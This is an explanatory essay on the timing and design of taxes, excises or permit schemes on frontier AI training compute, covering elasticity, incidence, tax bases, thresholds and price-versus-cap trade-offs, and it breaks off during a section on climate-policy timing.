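# When to tax or price the compute used for frontier AI training

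## What a levy on training compute is and what timing means

A compute levy is a mandatory charge that rises with how much computing a company uses to develop or run AI models. Like a carbon tax, it leaves the activity legal but puts a price on it, and companies decide how much is still worth doing. Supporters expect the most capable AI systems to create dangers and costs that their makers do not bear. Opponents expect a charge to slow a useful technology and push it abroad. The disagreement is about both whether to have a levy and when to start it. A government could start charging before AI systems reach abilities that might cause a catastrophe, or wait until they do.

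### Compute and the frontier training run

Compute means the computing work behind AI models, and also the chips that do it. The unit of work is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single step of arithmetic such as a multiplication. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second, and the size of a job in total FLOP. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, likens that total to the distance a car has travelled. Developers use compute first for training, which produces the model, and then for inference, when the model answers its users. One answer takes very little compute, but a popular model can use more in answering its users than it took to train.

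A frontier training run produces one of the most capable models of its day and uses a large cluster of chips for months. OpenAI trained GPT-4 on around 25,000 Nvidia chips for 90 to 100 days, according to leaked data cited in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* As of mid-2026, the largest known run was xAI's Grok 4, which the research group Epoch AI estimates took about 5×10^26 FLOP. The first model to pass 10^26 FLOP did so in February 2025. Based on the trend since then, Epoch AI projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027.

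Epoch AI estimates in *Trends in AI*, updated on 5 November 2026, that frontier training compute has grown fivefold each year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. The cost of training has grown more slowly, by a factor of 3.5 each year, because chips deliver more performance per dollar. Since 2023, performance per dollar has risen by about 49 percent a year, with a 90 percent range of 36 to 66 percent. It rose almost not at all until mid-2024, then close to doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

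The estimates cover different periods but are roughly consistent. If budgets grow 3.5-fold a year and each dollar buys 1.49 times as much compute, total compute grows about 5.2-fold. Most of the growth therefore comes from companies spending more, and a levy acts directly on that spending. The start date matters because, if this trend holds, delaying the levy by one year would mean frontier runs are five times as large when it begins, and delaying it by two years would mean they are twenty-five times as large.

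### A charge equal to the harm

The standard economic argument for a levy goes back to Arthur Pigou, who wrote in 1920 that markets fail when an activity harms people who have no part in it. A Pigouvian tax charges the person responsible an amount equal to the cost of that harm.

Suppose a laboratory buys training compute in blocks of 10^26 FLOP at $100 million each (all figures here are invented). The first block is worth $300 million to it, the second $200 million, the third $140 million, the fourth $110 million and the fifth $80 million, so it buys four. Suppose also that each block adds a one-in-a-thousand chance of an accident that would cost other people $50 billion. The expected harm is $50 million a block, and the laboratory pays none of it. The third block brings the laboratory a net gain of $40 million and the fourth $10 million, both less than the expected harm to others. A tax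 of $50 million a block raises the price to $150 million, so the laboratory buys only two, and society is $50 million better off in expectation. The $100 million the laboratory pays in tax is a transfer to the government, not a loss to society as a whole.

In practice, nobody knows whether the probability of catastrophe is one in a thousand, so a government that sets the rate is guessing. Faivre and Cen (*Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, 2026) count catastrophic risk among the costs that AI companies impose on others, but call its probability and expected harm "inherently speculative".

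The harm per block of compute can also change over time, which makes it harder to decide when to start the tax. If today's models cannot cause a catastrophe, the direct harm from training one more of them is close to zero, and so is the textbook tax rate. On that simple reading, the tax should start only when models become dangerous. Anyone who wants to start earlier has to show either that training today increases later harm, for instance by speeding up the arrival of dangerous models, or that the levy needs to be in place before those models arrive.

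### Three forms of levy

The most direct form is a tax per FLOP. It needs a rule for what to count, and *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* found no agreed standard. Most estimates cover only the final run of pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns from a very large body of data. A tax on that count would leave later refinement untaxed, giving developers a reason to shift work there.

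A fixed dollar rate per FLOP also rises relative to the price of compute as chips improve. In the example above, the $50 million charge adds 50 percent to the price of a block. If compute per dollar improves by 49 percent a year, the same block costs about $20 million after four years, and the unchanged tax is roughly two and a half times that price. To keep the burden constant, a legislature would have to lower the rate every year.

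An excise on data-centre receipts avoids counting FLOP. The data centre's operator pays a percentage of what it earns from selling computing services, so the charge per FLOP falls as compute gets cheaper. But a company that trains a model in its own data centre has no such sales to tax. The Senate Finance Committee Democratic Staff's *Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers* (2026) addresses this with "deemed" receipts. For the biggest operators and customers, tax officials would add up part of the cost of buildings and equipment, yearly running expenses and a profit margin, and tax that sum whenever it exceeded actual receipts.

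Such an excise also falls on much more than frontier training. According to Epoch AI, the leading laboratories probably use less than half of the world's AI compute, and much of their share goes to serving customers. The sums involved are still large. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. At that pace, a 3 percent charge would raise about $1.2 billion a year from Anthropic alone.

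With auctioned permits, the government fixes the quantity of compute and bidders set the price. A developer must hold a permit for every unit it uses and can sell permits it does not need. Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, propose this type of market for AI, though they aim to make running models more efficient, not to make training safer. They note that many emissions schemes give permits away free, often as a fixed fraction of each company's past use. That rule suits an industry whose output is roughly stable. If a developer's training compute would otherwise grow fivefold in a year, an allowance of 90 percent of last year's use would cut its planned compute by 82 percent. A tax would let the developer decide how much to cut, whereas under a cap the market sets the price, which could go very high with growth this fast.

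### Capability thresholds and compute thresholds

Rules that apply only to dangerous models need a threshold to identify them. A capability threshold is a level of ability, such as being able to automate AI research, above which a model is dangerous enough to need new rules. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute used as a proxy for ability. Compute is easier to work with because a developer can estimate it before training and an inspector can check it afterwards, while ability can be observed only by testing or using the model.

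The European Union's AI Act uses both a capability threshold and a compute threshold. Under *Article 51*, a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if it has "high impact capabilities". The law presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has those capabilities, and lets the Commission change that number. *Recital 111*, which explains the rule, calls training compute "one of the relevant approximations" for what a model can do. It counts the compute used for fine-tuning and generating synthetic data as well as for pre-training.

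The recital also defines high-impact capabilities as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models on record. The European threshold therefore marks the frontier rather than a fixed level of danger. The 10^25 FLOP figure has also become dated, because Grok 4 used about fifty times as much compute, a gap that fivefold annual growth covers in under two and a half years. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission had not committed to an update. A levy that started at a fixed compute threshold would become dated in the same way.

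### What the levy is for

In *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, Gordon and Patel criticize American lawmakers for starting to choose among AI taxes before deciding what purpose a tax should serve. When to impose a tax depends on that purpose.

A levy meant to reduce catastrophic risk works by making training runs smaller or later, and the money it raises is incidental. Faivre and Cen argue that when making a product causes irreversible harm, the charge should fall close to production rather than on the customer. That favours taxing training over taxing use. The right start date depends on when dangerous abilities arrive and on what holding back training before then would achieve.

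If the goal is to raise revenue, the argument favors starting a compute tax late. In *The future of tax policy*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) compare a compute tax today to taxing steel during the industrial revolution. In the working paper behind that article, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) reason that compute is capital, which the economy builds to produce other things, and a classic result in public finance holds that governments should tax final consumption rather than inputs. They would introduce compute taxes mainly in a hypothetical later economy where AI systems own and reinvest most of what they produce. In one of their worked cases, AI capital earns 20 percent a year and the best tax rate on it is about 11 percent, a figure that depends mainly on how patient people are about consumption. Their result is a good reason not to use compute taxes as an ordinary source of revenue now, but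 it does not count against a charge that corrects a harm, because the calculation leaves out the dangers of AI.

When to introduce a levy in response to job loss depends on its aim. If the aim is to pay for support, the levy can follow the losses. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, would tax use instead of training, through a surcharge on each token (a fragment of text) that a model processes for a customer. If the aim is to steer inventors towards tools that help workers instead of replacing them, the tax has to come early. Korinek and Lockwood accept that a compute tax could do some of this steering, but only while human labour still has substantial value. Their working paper therefore supports waiting to tax if the aim is to fund support, and taxing early if the aim is to steer invention.

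Grid costs are the simplest case. They arise when a data centre connects to the network, so the charge should apply then, regardless of what the centre's models can do. TechRadar's *US AI data centers over 20MW could now cover more grid costs* reports that the US Senate has passed a bill that would make data centres drawing more than 20 megawatts pay more towards electricity infrastructure. The House has yet to act on it.

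One levy cannot serve all these goals equally well. Gordon and Patel point out that a tax that sharply reduces AI use destroys its own tax base, while one that raises substantial revenue does little to slow AI down. The effects of a data-centre tax set to raise revenue are therefore weak evidence of what a levy meant to reduce catastrophic risk would do. The dispute over whether to act before or after dangerous capabilities appear is mainly about catastrophic risk.

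No tax, excise or permit scheme on frontier training compute appears to be in force anywhere as of early December 2026. Public surveys of AI taxes cover the United States much better than other countries, so a small scheme elsewhere could have gone unnoticed. The closest enacted measure is Virginia's excise on the electricity that data centres consume, which TaxProf Blog's *Virginia Rewrites the Tax Bargain for AI Data Centers* (2026) describes. Lawmakers kept the state's sales-tax exemption for certain data-centre equipment in the same deal. The federal data-centre excises that Mayer Brown's *The Outlook For Data Center Tax Policy In The 120th Congress* (2026) lists were all still proposals on 20 November, and none singles out training.

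### Four timetables

A government that wants a levy against catastrophic risk can choose among four broad timetables.

1. It charges the full rate now, at its best estimate of the harm.
2. It charges a low rate now and writes a rate schedule into the law, so that companies know years ahead what they will pay.
3. It passes the law now at a rate of zero and names a trigger, a measured event that switches the levy on.
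4. It passes nothing until models reach the capability threshold, and legislates then.

For the invented laboratory, suppose the right charge is $50 million per block of 10^26 FLOP, models cross the capability threshold at the start of Year 3, and a new law takes two years to pass and take effect. The charge per block would then be as follows.

| Timetable | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 |
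|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full rate now | $50m | $50m | $50m | $50m | $50m |
| Low rate, rising on a schedule | $5m | $15m | $30m | $50m | $50m |
| Law now, switched on by a trigger | $0 | $0 | $50m | $50m | $50m |
| Legislation after the threshold | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 | $50m |

The third and fourth rows differ only by the policy lag, the time between when a problem appears and when a law addressing it takes effect. The lag here is two years, and at fivefold annual growth the frontier run in Year 5 uses twenty-five times as much compute as the one in Year 3. The third row also assumes that the trigger activates on the right day. If it activates a year late, it loses half of its advantage over waiting.

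Each timetable has a different requirement. Charging in full now requires a defensible estimate of harm that has not yet occurred, and a schedule requires a forecast of how fast the danger will grow. A trigger requires an event that officials can observe and companies cannot easily hide or avoid. Waiting requires a legislature that can act faster than the models improve. A policy could also combine these approaches, for example by imposing a small charge now to build the system for measuring compute and collecting the money, and using a trigger for the full rate.

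## How a levy changes the size and date of training runs

A levy makes compute more expensive, so a laboratory buys less of it and its next training run is smaller. But frontier runs grow so quickly that a run the levy makes unaffordable today becomes affordable within months. A levy therefore mainly postpones runs of a given size.

### From a price to a delay

The elasticity of compute demand is the percentage fall in compute used when its price rises by 1 percent. A levy at rate r (0.5 for a 50 percent levy) multiplies the price of compute by 1 + r. If the elasticity, e, is the same at every price, the levy divides the compute used in a frontier run by (1 + r)^e. With an elasticity of 1, a 100 percent levy doubles the price and halves the compute used in the run.

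Growth then makes up the loss. If frontier compute grows by a factor g each year, it grows by g^d over d years, and a run of the original size takes place once g^d equals (1 + r)^e. Taking logarithms of both sides gives the delay in years:

d = e × ln(1 + r) / ln(g)

With fivefold annual growth and an elasticity of 1, a 100 percent levy delays a run by 0.69 / 1.61 = 0.43 years, or about 5 months, which is the time frontier compute takes to double. A 10 percent levy delays it by about three weeks, and a 3 percent levy by about one week. The table shows the delay in months for other elasticities.

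| Levy | e = 0.5 | e = 1 | e = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| 50 percent | 1.5 | 3.0 | 6.0 |
| 100 percent | 2.6 | 5.2 | 10.3 |
| 300 percent | 5.2 | 10.3 | 20.7 |

The hypothetical laboratory in the previous section halved its purchases when a tax raised the price by 50 percent, which implies an elasticity of about 1.7 and a delay of 5 months. Because the delay rises only with the logarithm of the price, each equal increase in the levy adds less delay than the one before. With an elasticity of 1, postponing a run by a year requires a levy of 400 percent.

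### Slowing growth takes a rising rate

A constant levy delays frontier training runs by about 5 months. Compute then grows fivefold a year again, so the delay stays the same for as long as the levy lasts.

A government that wants frontier compute to grow more slowly has to keep raising the levy. If it wants compute to grow fourfold a year instead of fivefold, compute must be at 4/5 of its untaxed level after one year and 16/25 after two. With an elasticity of 1, the price including the levy must rise by 25 percent a year relative to the untaxed price. The levy is therefore 25 percent after one year, 56 percent after two, 95 percent after three and 205 percent after five. The delay grows too. A training run due at the end of the third year comes almost 6 months late, and one due at the end of the sixth comes almost a year late.

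These rates depend heavily on the elasticity. To slow growth by the same amount, the levy has to reach about 280 percent after three years if the elasticity is 0.5, but only about 40 percent if it is 2.

A tax fixed in dollars per FLOP rises relative to the price of compute without new legislation, as long as compute gets cheaper. If the tax starts at 50 percent of the price and compute per dollar improves by 49 percent a year, Epoch AI's recent figure, it reaches 75 percent of the price after one year, 111 percent after two and 165 percent after three. With an elasticity of 1, growth in frontier compute drops from fivefold to between 4.3-fold and 4.0-fold a year. The rising tax burden is useful to a legislature that wants slower growth, though one that wants a constant burden has to keep cutting the rate. But the schedule depends on chip prices, which do not always fall, as the events of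 2026 showed.

### Better algorithms shorten the delay

Risk depends on when models reach a given ability, and that date depends on more than the number of FLOP, because researchers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computing. The usual measure that accounts for both is effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency.

If algorithms improve by a factor of a each year, effective compute grows by a factor of g × a, and the delay becomes e × ln(1 + r) / ln(g × a). *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* (Hao and Merrill, 2026) gives the latest figure for a as 3, taken from Epoch AI's dashboard in May 2026. Effective compute then grows fifteenfold a year, and a 100 percent levy delays a given ability by about 3 months instead of 5. If algorithms improved tenfold a year, the delay would be about 2 months.

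This calculation assumes that algorithmic progress continues at the same pace whatever compute costs. A levy might speed it up by encouraging research into efficiency, but it might also slow it down, because finding better algorithms takes compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats compute for experiments as a separate input to algorithmic progress and notes that laboratories often devote a large part of their compute to experiments. If a levy covers those experiments too, and algorithmic progress depends only on them, every experiment happens 5 months late and the discoveries eventually come 5 months late. The delay to a given ability would then start at 3 months and lengthen towards 5.

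How long a levy delays a training run depends on whether researchers can substitute for compute. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates this with data on four leading AI companies from 2014 to 2024. In its baseline model, compute and labour are strong substitutes, so a laboratory facing a levy could hire more people, run fewer experiments and lose little progress. In an alternative model, which accounts for useful experiments growing along with frontier models, the two are strong complements, so extra researchers are almost no help without extra chips. The same data therefore support opposite answers, and the paper describes its measures of research compute and wages as weak. For now, 3 to 5 months is a fair range for the delay from a 100 percent levy on all research and training compute, provided the elasticity is 1 and the levy is passed on in the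 price that laboratories pay.

### Who pays when chips are scarce

The formula holds only if sellers of compute keep their pre-tax price the same, which they will not do when chips are scarce.

The stock of AI chips is nearly fixed over a period of months, because new factories and data centres take years to build. Nvidia's H100 chip rented for $2.74 an hour in mid-October 2026, according to the transaction index in EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). If a government put a 20 percent levy on all compute and owners tried to charge $3.29 including the levy, some buyers would drop out and chips would stand idle. An idle chip earns nothing, so owners would cut their price until every chip was busy again, which happens when buyers pay $2.74 in total. The owner would then keep $2.28 and the government would take $0.46. The levy would shift money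 from chip owners to the government without changing the amount of computing.

The levy's incidence, meaning who ends up paying it, depends on how supply and demand respond to price. If s is the supply elasticity (the percentage rise in compute supplied when its price rises by 1 percent) and e is the demand elasticity, buyers pay roughly s / (s + e) of the levy. If s is 0.25 and e is 1, buyers pay only a fifth, and a 100 percent levy delays a run by one month instead of the five months it would if they paid all of it. Over several years supply is more flexible, and the levy does reduce the amount of compute because lower receipts discourage companies from ordering chips and building data centres, but a government cannot count on this effect within a year.

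A levy may reduce training even less than it reduces total compute use. When it raises the price of compute, the buyers who value compute least drop out first, and a laboratory competing for the lead is unlikely to be one of them.

In the short run, when the supply of chips is fixed, a levy on training alone reduces training more than a broader levy would, because owners can shift chips to untaxed uses. Suppose training and serving customers each use half of the chips, and demand for each has a price elasticity of 1. A 100 percent levy on training makes owners shift chips towards serving customers, which lowers the rental price by a quarter. Training buyers then pay one and a half times the old price, including the levy, and use a third less compute, so runs come 3 months late. An even narrower levy has a larger effect on the runs it covers. If those runs use only a tenth of all chips, the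 rental price hardly falls and the delay is nearly 5 months.

### What the 2026 price rise shows

Chip prices rose in 2026 much as they might under a large levy. Between January and late October, the rental price rose 160 percent for Nvidia's H200, 120 percent for the newer B200 and 35 percent for the H100, according to Ornn Data figures reported in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. Even the six-year-old A100 cost more than at the start of the year, although old chips normally lose value every year.

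Compute prices more than doubled while AI use kept growing, but this does not show that a 100 percent levy would have no effect. Prices rose because demand grew faster than supply, and nobody knows how much more compute laboratories would have bought if prices had stayed at January's level.

The episode supports two weaker conclusions. Some buyers were willing to pay more than twice the January price for a B200, so a modest levy would not have priced them out. Higher prices also did not bring in enough chips to stop the rise, which suggests that supply was inelastic and that a levy on all compute would have come mostly out of chip owners' gains. Both conclusions apply to the open rental market, but the leading laboratories get much of their compute through long contracts or from their own data centres.

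The fixed-dollar tax described above would also have weakened as rents rose in a year of intense demand. If set at half the January rent of a B200, it would have been only 23 percent of the rent by late October. A percentage levy would need a rule on which price to use, because the price is hard to measure. In the same week, EconoTimes reported a median advertised rate of $3.53 an hour for the H100, 29 percent above the transaction index, though from only 36 listings.

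### Estimates of the elasticity

No published study appears to measure how demand for training compute responds to its price. The closest evidence comes from the tokens that AI companies sell.

*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) reports preliminary short-run elasticities just above one, using data from Microsoft's cloud service and from OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes customers' requests on to many models. These estimates are the best support for using e = 1, but they probably overstate the response to a levy. They reflect price differences between companies that offer the same model, so part of the response is customers switching to a cheaper seller. Customers could not avoid a levy this way if it raised every seller's price.

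*State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, concludes that demand as a whole is inelastic. Companies with critical tasks keep paying for the best models, while hobbyists move quickly to cheap ones. There is also some evidence of elastic demand, since people found so many new uses for very cheap models that total consumption rose. In September, however, Fortune (2026) reported that cheaper tokens had not caused a surge in demand for the best models. Ara Khazarian, chief economist at the payments company Ramp, called this a "crack in the AI thesis".

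Token sales are only an indirect guide to training, because a laboratory bases its decision on a training run on the revenue it expects from the finished model. Hao and Merrill model this decision for a single company, which chooses how large a model to build, how much data to train it on and how many tokens to sell. Customers pay more for a better model, but each improvement in quality costs more than the last. Training takes 6 FLOP per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) per token of training data.

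In the paper's default case, the price of a token rises with the logarithm of quality. If the company has all the data it wants and only the cost of compute limits it, the best model size and the best amount of data both grow about in proportion to the FLOP that a dollar buys. Training compute is proportional to the product of the two, so it grows with the square of FLOP per dollar. A 100 percent levy halves the compute that a dollar buys, which cuts training compute to a quarter. That implies an elasticity of 2, and it could reach almost 3 in the most permissive case. When data is the limit, the company uses all the data it has and builds the model that fits it. A levy then changes the company's profits but not the size of the run, so the elasticity is 0.

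Hao and Merrill do not state these elasticities, and since they prove only upper bounds, the true response could be smaller than 2. They also assume a monopoly, and the price of compute in their model covers serving customers as well as training. Even so, the contrast between the two cases matters, because a 100 percent levy would delay a run by 10 months if laboratories are short of money for compute, but not at all if they are short of data.

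Their model gives no reason to think that laboratories ignore prices. In the default case, they calculate that spending on profitable training can grow at most 4.1-fold a year, and actual spending has grown about 3.5-fold. They also observe fivefold annual growth, but that figure counts FLOP rather than dollars, so it does not show that laboratories have exceeded the limit.

### What to tax

The choice of tax base decides both what the levy slows down and how easily companies escape it.

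The narrowest base is the final training run of a released model. It is aimed at the frontier, and if the taxed runs use a small share of all chips it has a strong effect on them. But it misses experiments, and it misses much of what makes a modern model capable. Epoch AI, in an essay written with members of Google DeepMind's policy team, lists three kinds of computing that a count of pre-training and later refinement can leave out:

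- distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one
- the generation of synthetic training data by other models
- the training of reward models, which grade a model's answers while it learns

A levy on a distilled model's own training run can miss nearly all the compute behind the model. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of the abilities of the model it imitated and took 3 percent of the compute. For Microsoft's phi-4, synthetic data came to about a quarter of the pre-training budget. Some FLOP also add more ability than others. OpenAI's o1 gained its reasoning ability from extra training that probably took less than 10 percent of the compute of GPT-4o's pre-training, yet its score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, rose from 48 to 77 percent. Part of that gain came from using more compute to answer each question. A levy at one rate per FLOP would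 have charged very little for one of the largest recent jumps in ability.

Taxing all research and training compute closes most of these gaps and also slows algorithmic progress. Inspectors would have to distinguish research from customer service, which run on the same chips. Irwin and colleagues point out that cloud companies already record whether a job is training or inference, but generating synthetic data counts as inference in those records even though its purpose is training. Faivre and Cen worry about the effect on companies that build on someone else's model. Most of these companies train the model further to suit their needs, and a tax on all training would push them to use it unchanged, even where the extra training makes it safer. Exempting small runs would avoid most of this problem.

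A levy on all compute doesn't have to distinguish frontier training from other uses, so a company gains nothing by relabelling its work. But while chips are scarce, the levy mainly takes money from chip owners, and it taxes a hospital's use of AI at the same rate as a frontier training run.

Tokens are the tax base furthest from training. Irwin and colleagues propose a token surcharge that would fall only on final customers and exempt businesses that use AI to make something else. They concede that FLOP are probably easier to audit. Companies can split the same text into different numbers of tokens, and hidden reasoning never appears in the answer. Under their plan, cloud companies would check token counts from the outside, fall back on a standard charge for each type of model if that fails, and inspect the model itself as a last resort. Only inspection works today, and companies that run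 open models on their own hardware would escape all three methods.

Their main argument against a FLOP tax is that it does not track economic value. If a company halves the computing needed to write the same website, its FLOP tax also halves, although the website replaces just as much human work. That is a real defect in a levy on job losses. A FLOP tax on training has the same problem, because a laboratory that uses better algorithms to reach a dangerous ability with half the FLOP pays half the tax. A token tax would not help, because it does not charge for training at all.

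A token tax could still slow training by reducing the revenue that pays for it. If laboratories set training budgets in proportion to revenue and absorbed a 10 percent token tax in full, runs would happen about three weeks later, as they would under a 10 percent levy on compute. If they passed the tax on to customers, the effect would depend on how many customers left. Irwin and colleagues list this as an open research question.

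| Tax base | Main gap | Effect on frontier training while chips are scarce |
|---|---|---|
| Final training run | Experiments, distillation, synthetic data, reward models | Strong on the runs it covers, easy to avoid |
| All research and training | Work that companies record as customer service | Moderate to strong, and slows algorithms too |
| All compute | Few within the country | Weak until supply adjusts |
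| Tokens sold | Training, internal use, self-hosted models | Indirect, through revenue |

The most promising tax base for a government that wants to delay dangerous models is all research and training compute above an exemption. Such a tax is harder to administer than one on everything a data centre does.

### The 2023 proposal to tax data

In 2023, Sammet and Wale made an early attempt to write such a levy as a formula, at a hackathon that the AI safety group Apart Research organised on ways to slow progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI). They called it a data tax. They based it on the amount of training data multiplied by the number of parameters, because a flat fee per byte would have taxed harmless work, such as counting the most common words on the internet. Small models and small datasets would be exempt.

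Training compute is also proportional to parameters times data, at about 6 FLOP per parameter per token. The linear version of the data tax is therefore a compute levy with a different rate for each type of data.

In their worked example, the tax on a model with 175 billion parameters and 45 terabytes of text is $1 billion, about 200 times the cost they assume for the training run. That works out to about 1.3 × 10^−16 dollars per parameter per byte. At that rate, the tax on a model that detects skin cancer from photographs is close to zero. The tax also depends heavily on how data is defined. The 45 terabytes are the text collected for GPT-3 before its developers filtered it. Faivre and Cen put GPT-3's training data at about 240 billion tokens, or roughly one terabyte, which would reduce the tax to about $21 million at the same rate.

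Sammet and Wale compare this linear tax with a convex one, where the charge rises faster than the size of the model. A convex tax can spare ordinary models almost entirely and make dangerous ones unaffordable, but the government has to know how large a dangerous model is. Suppose it sets the tax at $1 trillion for the size it thinks dangerous, and someone then reaches the same ability with half the parameters. A linear tax would fall to $500 billion, which would still stop everyone, but a steep convex tax might fall by a factor of a million, to $1 million. Such surprises are routine. If algorithms improve threefold a year, the compute needed for a given ability halves in less than eight months.

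The linear version is also harder to avoid, because splitting up the training doesn't change the total tax. Under a convex tax, a company could train on its data in several portions and pay the low starting rate on each, unless the rules added the portions together.

A reader who replied to Sammet and Wale questioned the comparison with carbon that their case rests on. A thousand motorists do about a thousand times the harm of one, so it makes sense to charge each of them the same rate. But the reader argued that the first company to train a new generation of frontier models creates most of the risk, and later companies that train similar models add much less. The reader suggested charging only for models close to the best existing one, for example those with at least 30 percent of its parameters. A tax is also most useful when there are too many polluters to deal with one by one, whereas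 probably fewer than five companies have a realistic chance of reaching AGI first. The reader thought that with so few companies, an international body could require permission for each run instead.

The point about the leader is right and counts against charging every company the same rate, but it is a less convincing reason to exempt the followers. A close follower pushes the leader to move faster, so taxing the follower can slow the leader too. Once models are dangerous in themselves, each additional company that has one also adds another chance of an accident or a theft. The reader conceded something close to this by limiting the argument to the time before AGI arrives. The small number of companies is the stronger objection, because it makes a direct limit on training runs practical.

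### A price or a limit

Martin Weitzman's *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), a general paper on regulation that does not discuss AI, gives the standard answer to whether a government should set a price or a quantity. It assumes that the regulator must choose before it knows how costly it will be for companies to cut back. The regulator therefore can't be sure how much companies will cut back under a tax, or how much a cap will cost them. Which mistake is worse depends on how steeply the marginal costs and marginal benefits of cutting back change as companies cut back further.

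Let b be how fast the harm from one more unit of compute rises as compute increases, and let c be how fast the value of one more unit to the company falls. Let σ² be the variance of the regulator's error about that value. With straight-line curves, the expected advantage of a tax over a cap is

σ² × (c − b) / (2c²)

The tax wins when c is larger than b, and the cap wins when b is larger.

A hypothetical laboratory pays $100 million for each block of compute. The government expects the fourth block to be worth $300 million to the laboratory, and each further block to be worth $50 million less than the one before. These estimates may be $50 million too high or too low. The fourth block would do $200 million of harm to others. On this information, a tax of $200 million per block and a cap of four blocks look equally good.

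Suppose first that every block does $200 million of harm, so b is zero. If the laboratory values compute more than expected, it buys a fifth block under the tax, and that block is worth exactly what it costs society. If it values compute less than expected, it stops at three, which is also the right amount. The cap wastes $25 million in either case by holding the laboratory at four.

Now suppose the harm rises steeply, from nothing at the third block to $200 million at the fourth and $400 million at the fifth. The laboratory responds to the tax as before, but a fifth block does far more harm than the tax on it covers. The best quantity is close to four whatever the laboratory's valuation. Compared with the ideal, the tax loses $80 million and the cap loses only $5 million.

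Applied to AI, the rule seems to favor a levy while models are far below a dangerous threshold and a cap once they are close to it. Far below the threshold, each extra block of compute brings models slightly closer to danger, by about the same amount each time. Near the threshold, the next block could produce a model able to cause a catastrophe.

A levy is a sound recommendation when training runs are far from the threshold, assuming it reaches the price laboratories pay. Recommending a cap when runs are close to the threshold depends on knowing where the threshold is. Weitzman's rule uses the harm the regulator expects, averaged over all the outcomes it considers possible. If the threshold could equally well lie anywhere between today's largest run and one a hundred times larger, each extra block of compute has about the same chance of crossing it. The expected harm per block is then high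 but nearly constant, and the rule again favours a tax, at a much higher rate. The expected harm per block rises steeply only once tests of actual models narrow down where the threshold is, so the case for a cap gets stronger as governments learn more about what models can do.

Two features of AI strengthen the case for a cap even before then. First, Weitzman's simple formula applies only if errors about the value of compute are uncorrelated with errors about its harm, and in AI the two are probably positively correlated. If models turn out to be more capable than expected, laboratories will want more compute and each FLOP will also be more dangerous, so a fixed tax allows the most computing just when it does the most harm. Second, demand is very uncertain. With elasticities anywhere from 0 to 2, a 100 percent levy might delay a run by 10 months or have no effect, whereas a limit on the size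 of runs holds at any elasticity, as long as the government can enforce it. Such large uncertainty increases the loss from choosing the wrong instrument, though it does not determine which instrument is better.

A government could cap the size of any single training run instead of issuing tradable permits. With so few companies at the frontier, a permit auction would invite collusion, and one rich laboratory could buy most of the permits. A cap on run size avoids both problems. The government could then charge a levy on all runs below the cap and lower the cap if tests show that the threshold is closer than it thought.

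## How the cost of restraint depends on when it starts

Most formal work on the timing of restraint comes from climate economists, who have argued since the 1990s about whether to cut emissions early or late. Some of their results do not hold for compute, but their models are still the best place to start because they show which assumptions favour acting early and which favour waiting.

### Spreading a cut over three years

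Suppose a law requires an industry to cut some activity by 60% of today's level within three years. Each cut lasts, and each year's cost is the square of the number of percentage points cut that year. Doubling a year's cut from 10 points to 20 raises its cost from 100 to 400, because hurrying means bidding for scarce workers and equipment. Cutting 20 points each year costs 1,200 in total, while making the whole cut in the last year costs 3,600.

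If technology halves the cost of a given cut each year, equal steps cost 700 and waiting costs 900. The cheapest path costs 514, with cuts of 8.6 points in the first year, 17.1 in the second and 34.3 in the third. It still starts in the first year, but with a cut less than half the size of an equal step. If costs fell by a factor of more than about 2.4 a year, waiting would be cheaper than equal steps, though the cheapest path would still begin with a small cut in the first year.

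Costs might instead fall only through practice. Suppose they halve once the industry has cut 20 points and fall to a third of their original level once it has cut 40. Waiting then costs 3,600 again, because the industry gets no practice until it starts cutting. The cheapest path is to cut about 15 points, then 20, then 25.

In all of these cases the industry pays once for each cut. If it instead has to pay every year, and the amount is the square of the total cut then in force, three equal steps cost 400, 1,600 and 3,600, and acting early only adds to the cost.

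| How costs behave | Equal steps | All in the last year | Cheapest path, points added per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay once, costs constant | 1,200 | 3,600 | 20, 20, 20 |
| Pay once, costs halve each year | 700 | 900 | 8.6, 17.1, 34.3 |
| Pay once, costs fall with practice | 733 | 3,600 | 15, 20, 25 |
| Pay every year for the total cut | 5,600 | 3,600 | 0, 0, 60 |

### A price that rises with the interest rate

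Many climate models start from a carbon budget, a fixed limit on total emissions over all years. A tonne uses up the same amount of the budget whenever someone emits it, so the cheapest plan makes the last tonne avoided cost the same in every year, after discounting. If avoiding a tonne next year were cheaper in today's money, it would pay to emit one more now and one fewer then. With an interest rate i and a price p₀ today, the price after t years is

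p₀ × (1 + i)^t

Under what economists call the Hotelling rule, the price is low at first and high later. In simple models, the cuts grow as the price rises.

Wigley, Richels and Edmonds (1996), in *Economic and Environmental Choices in the Stabilization of Atmospheric CO2 Concentrations*, made the best-known case for later emissions cuts. Their emission paths reach the same carbon dioxide concentrations as earlier official paths, but stay close to business as usual for longer and then fall faster. This would let power stations run to the end of their working lives and allow time for better technology to arrive. But they considered economics only qualitatively, so they did not prove that waiting is cheapest. In its third assessment, the IPCC, the United Nations' panel on climate science, cited other work supporting earlier cuts, because economies change slowly and the world might need a stricter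 limit.

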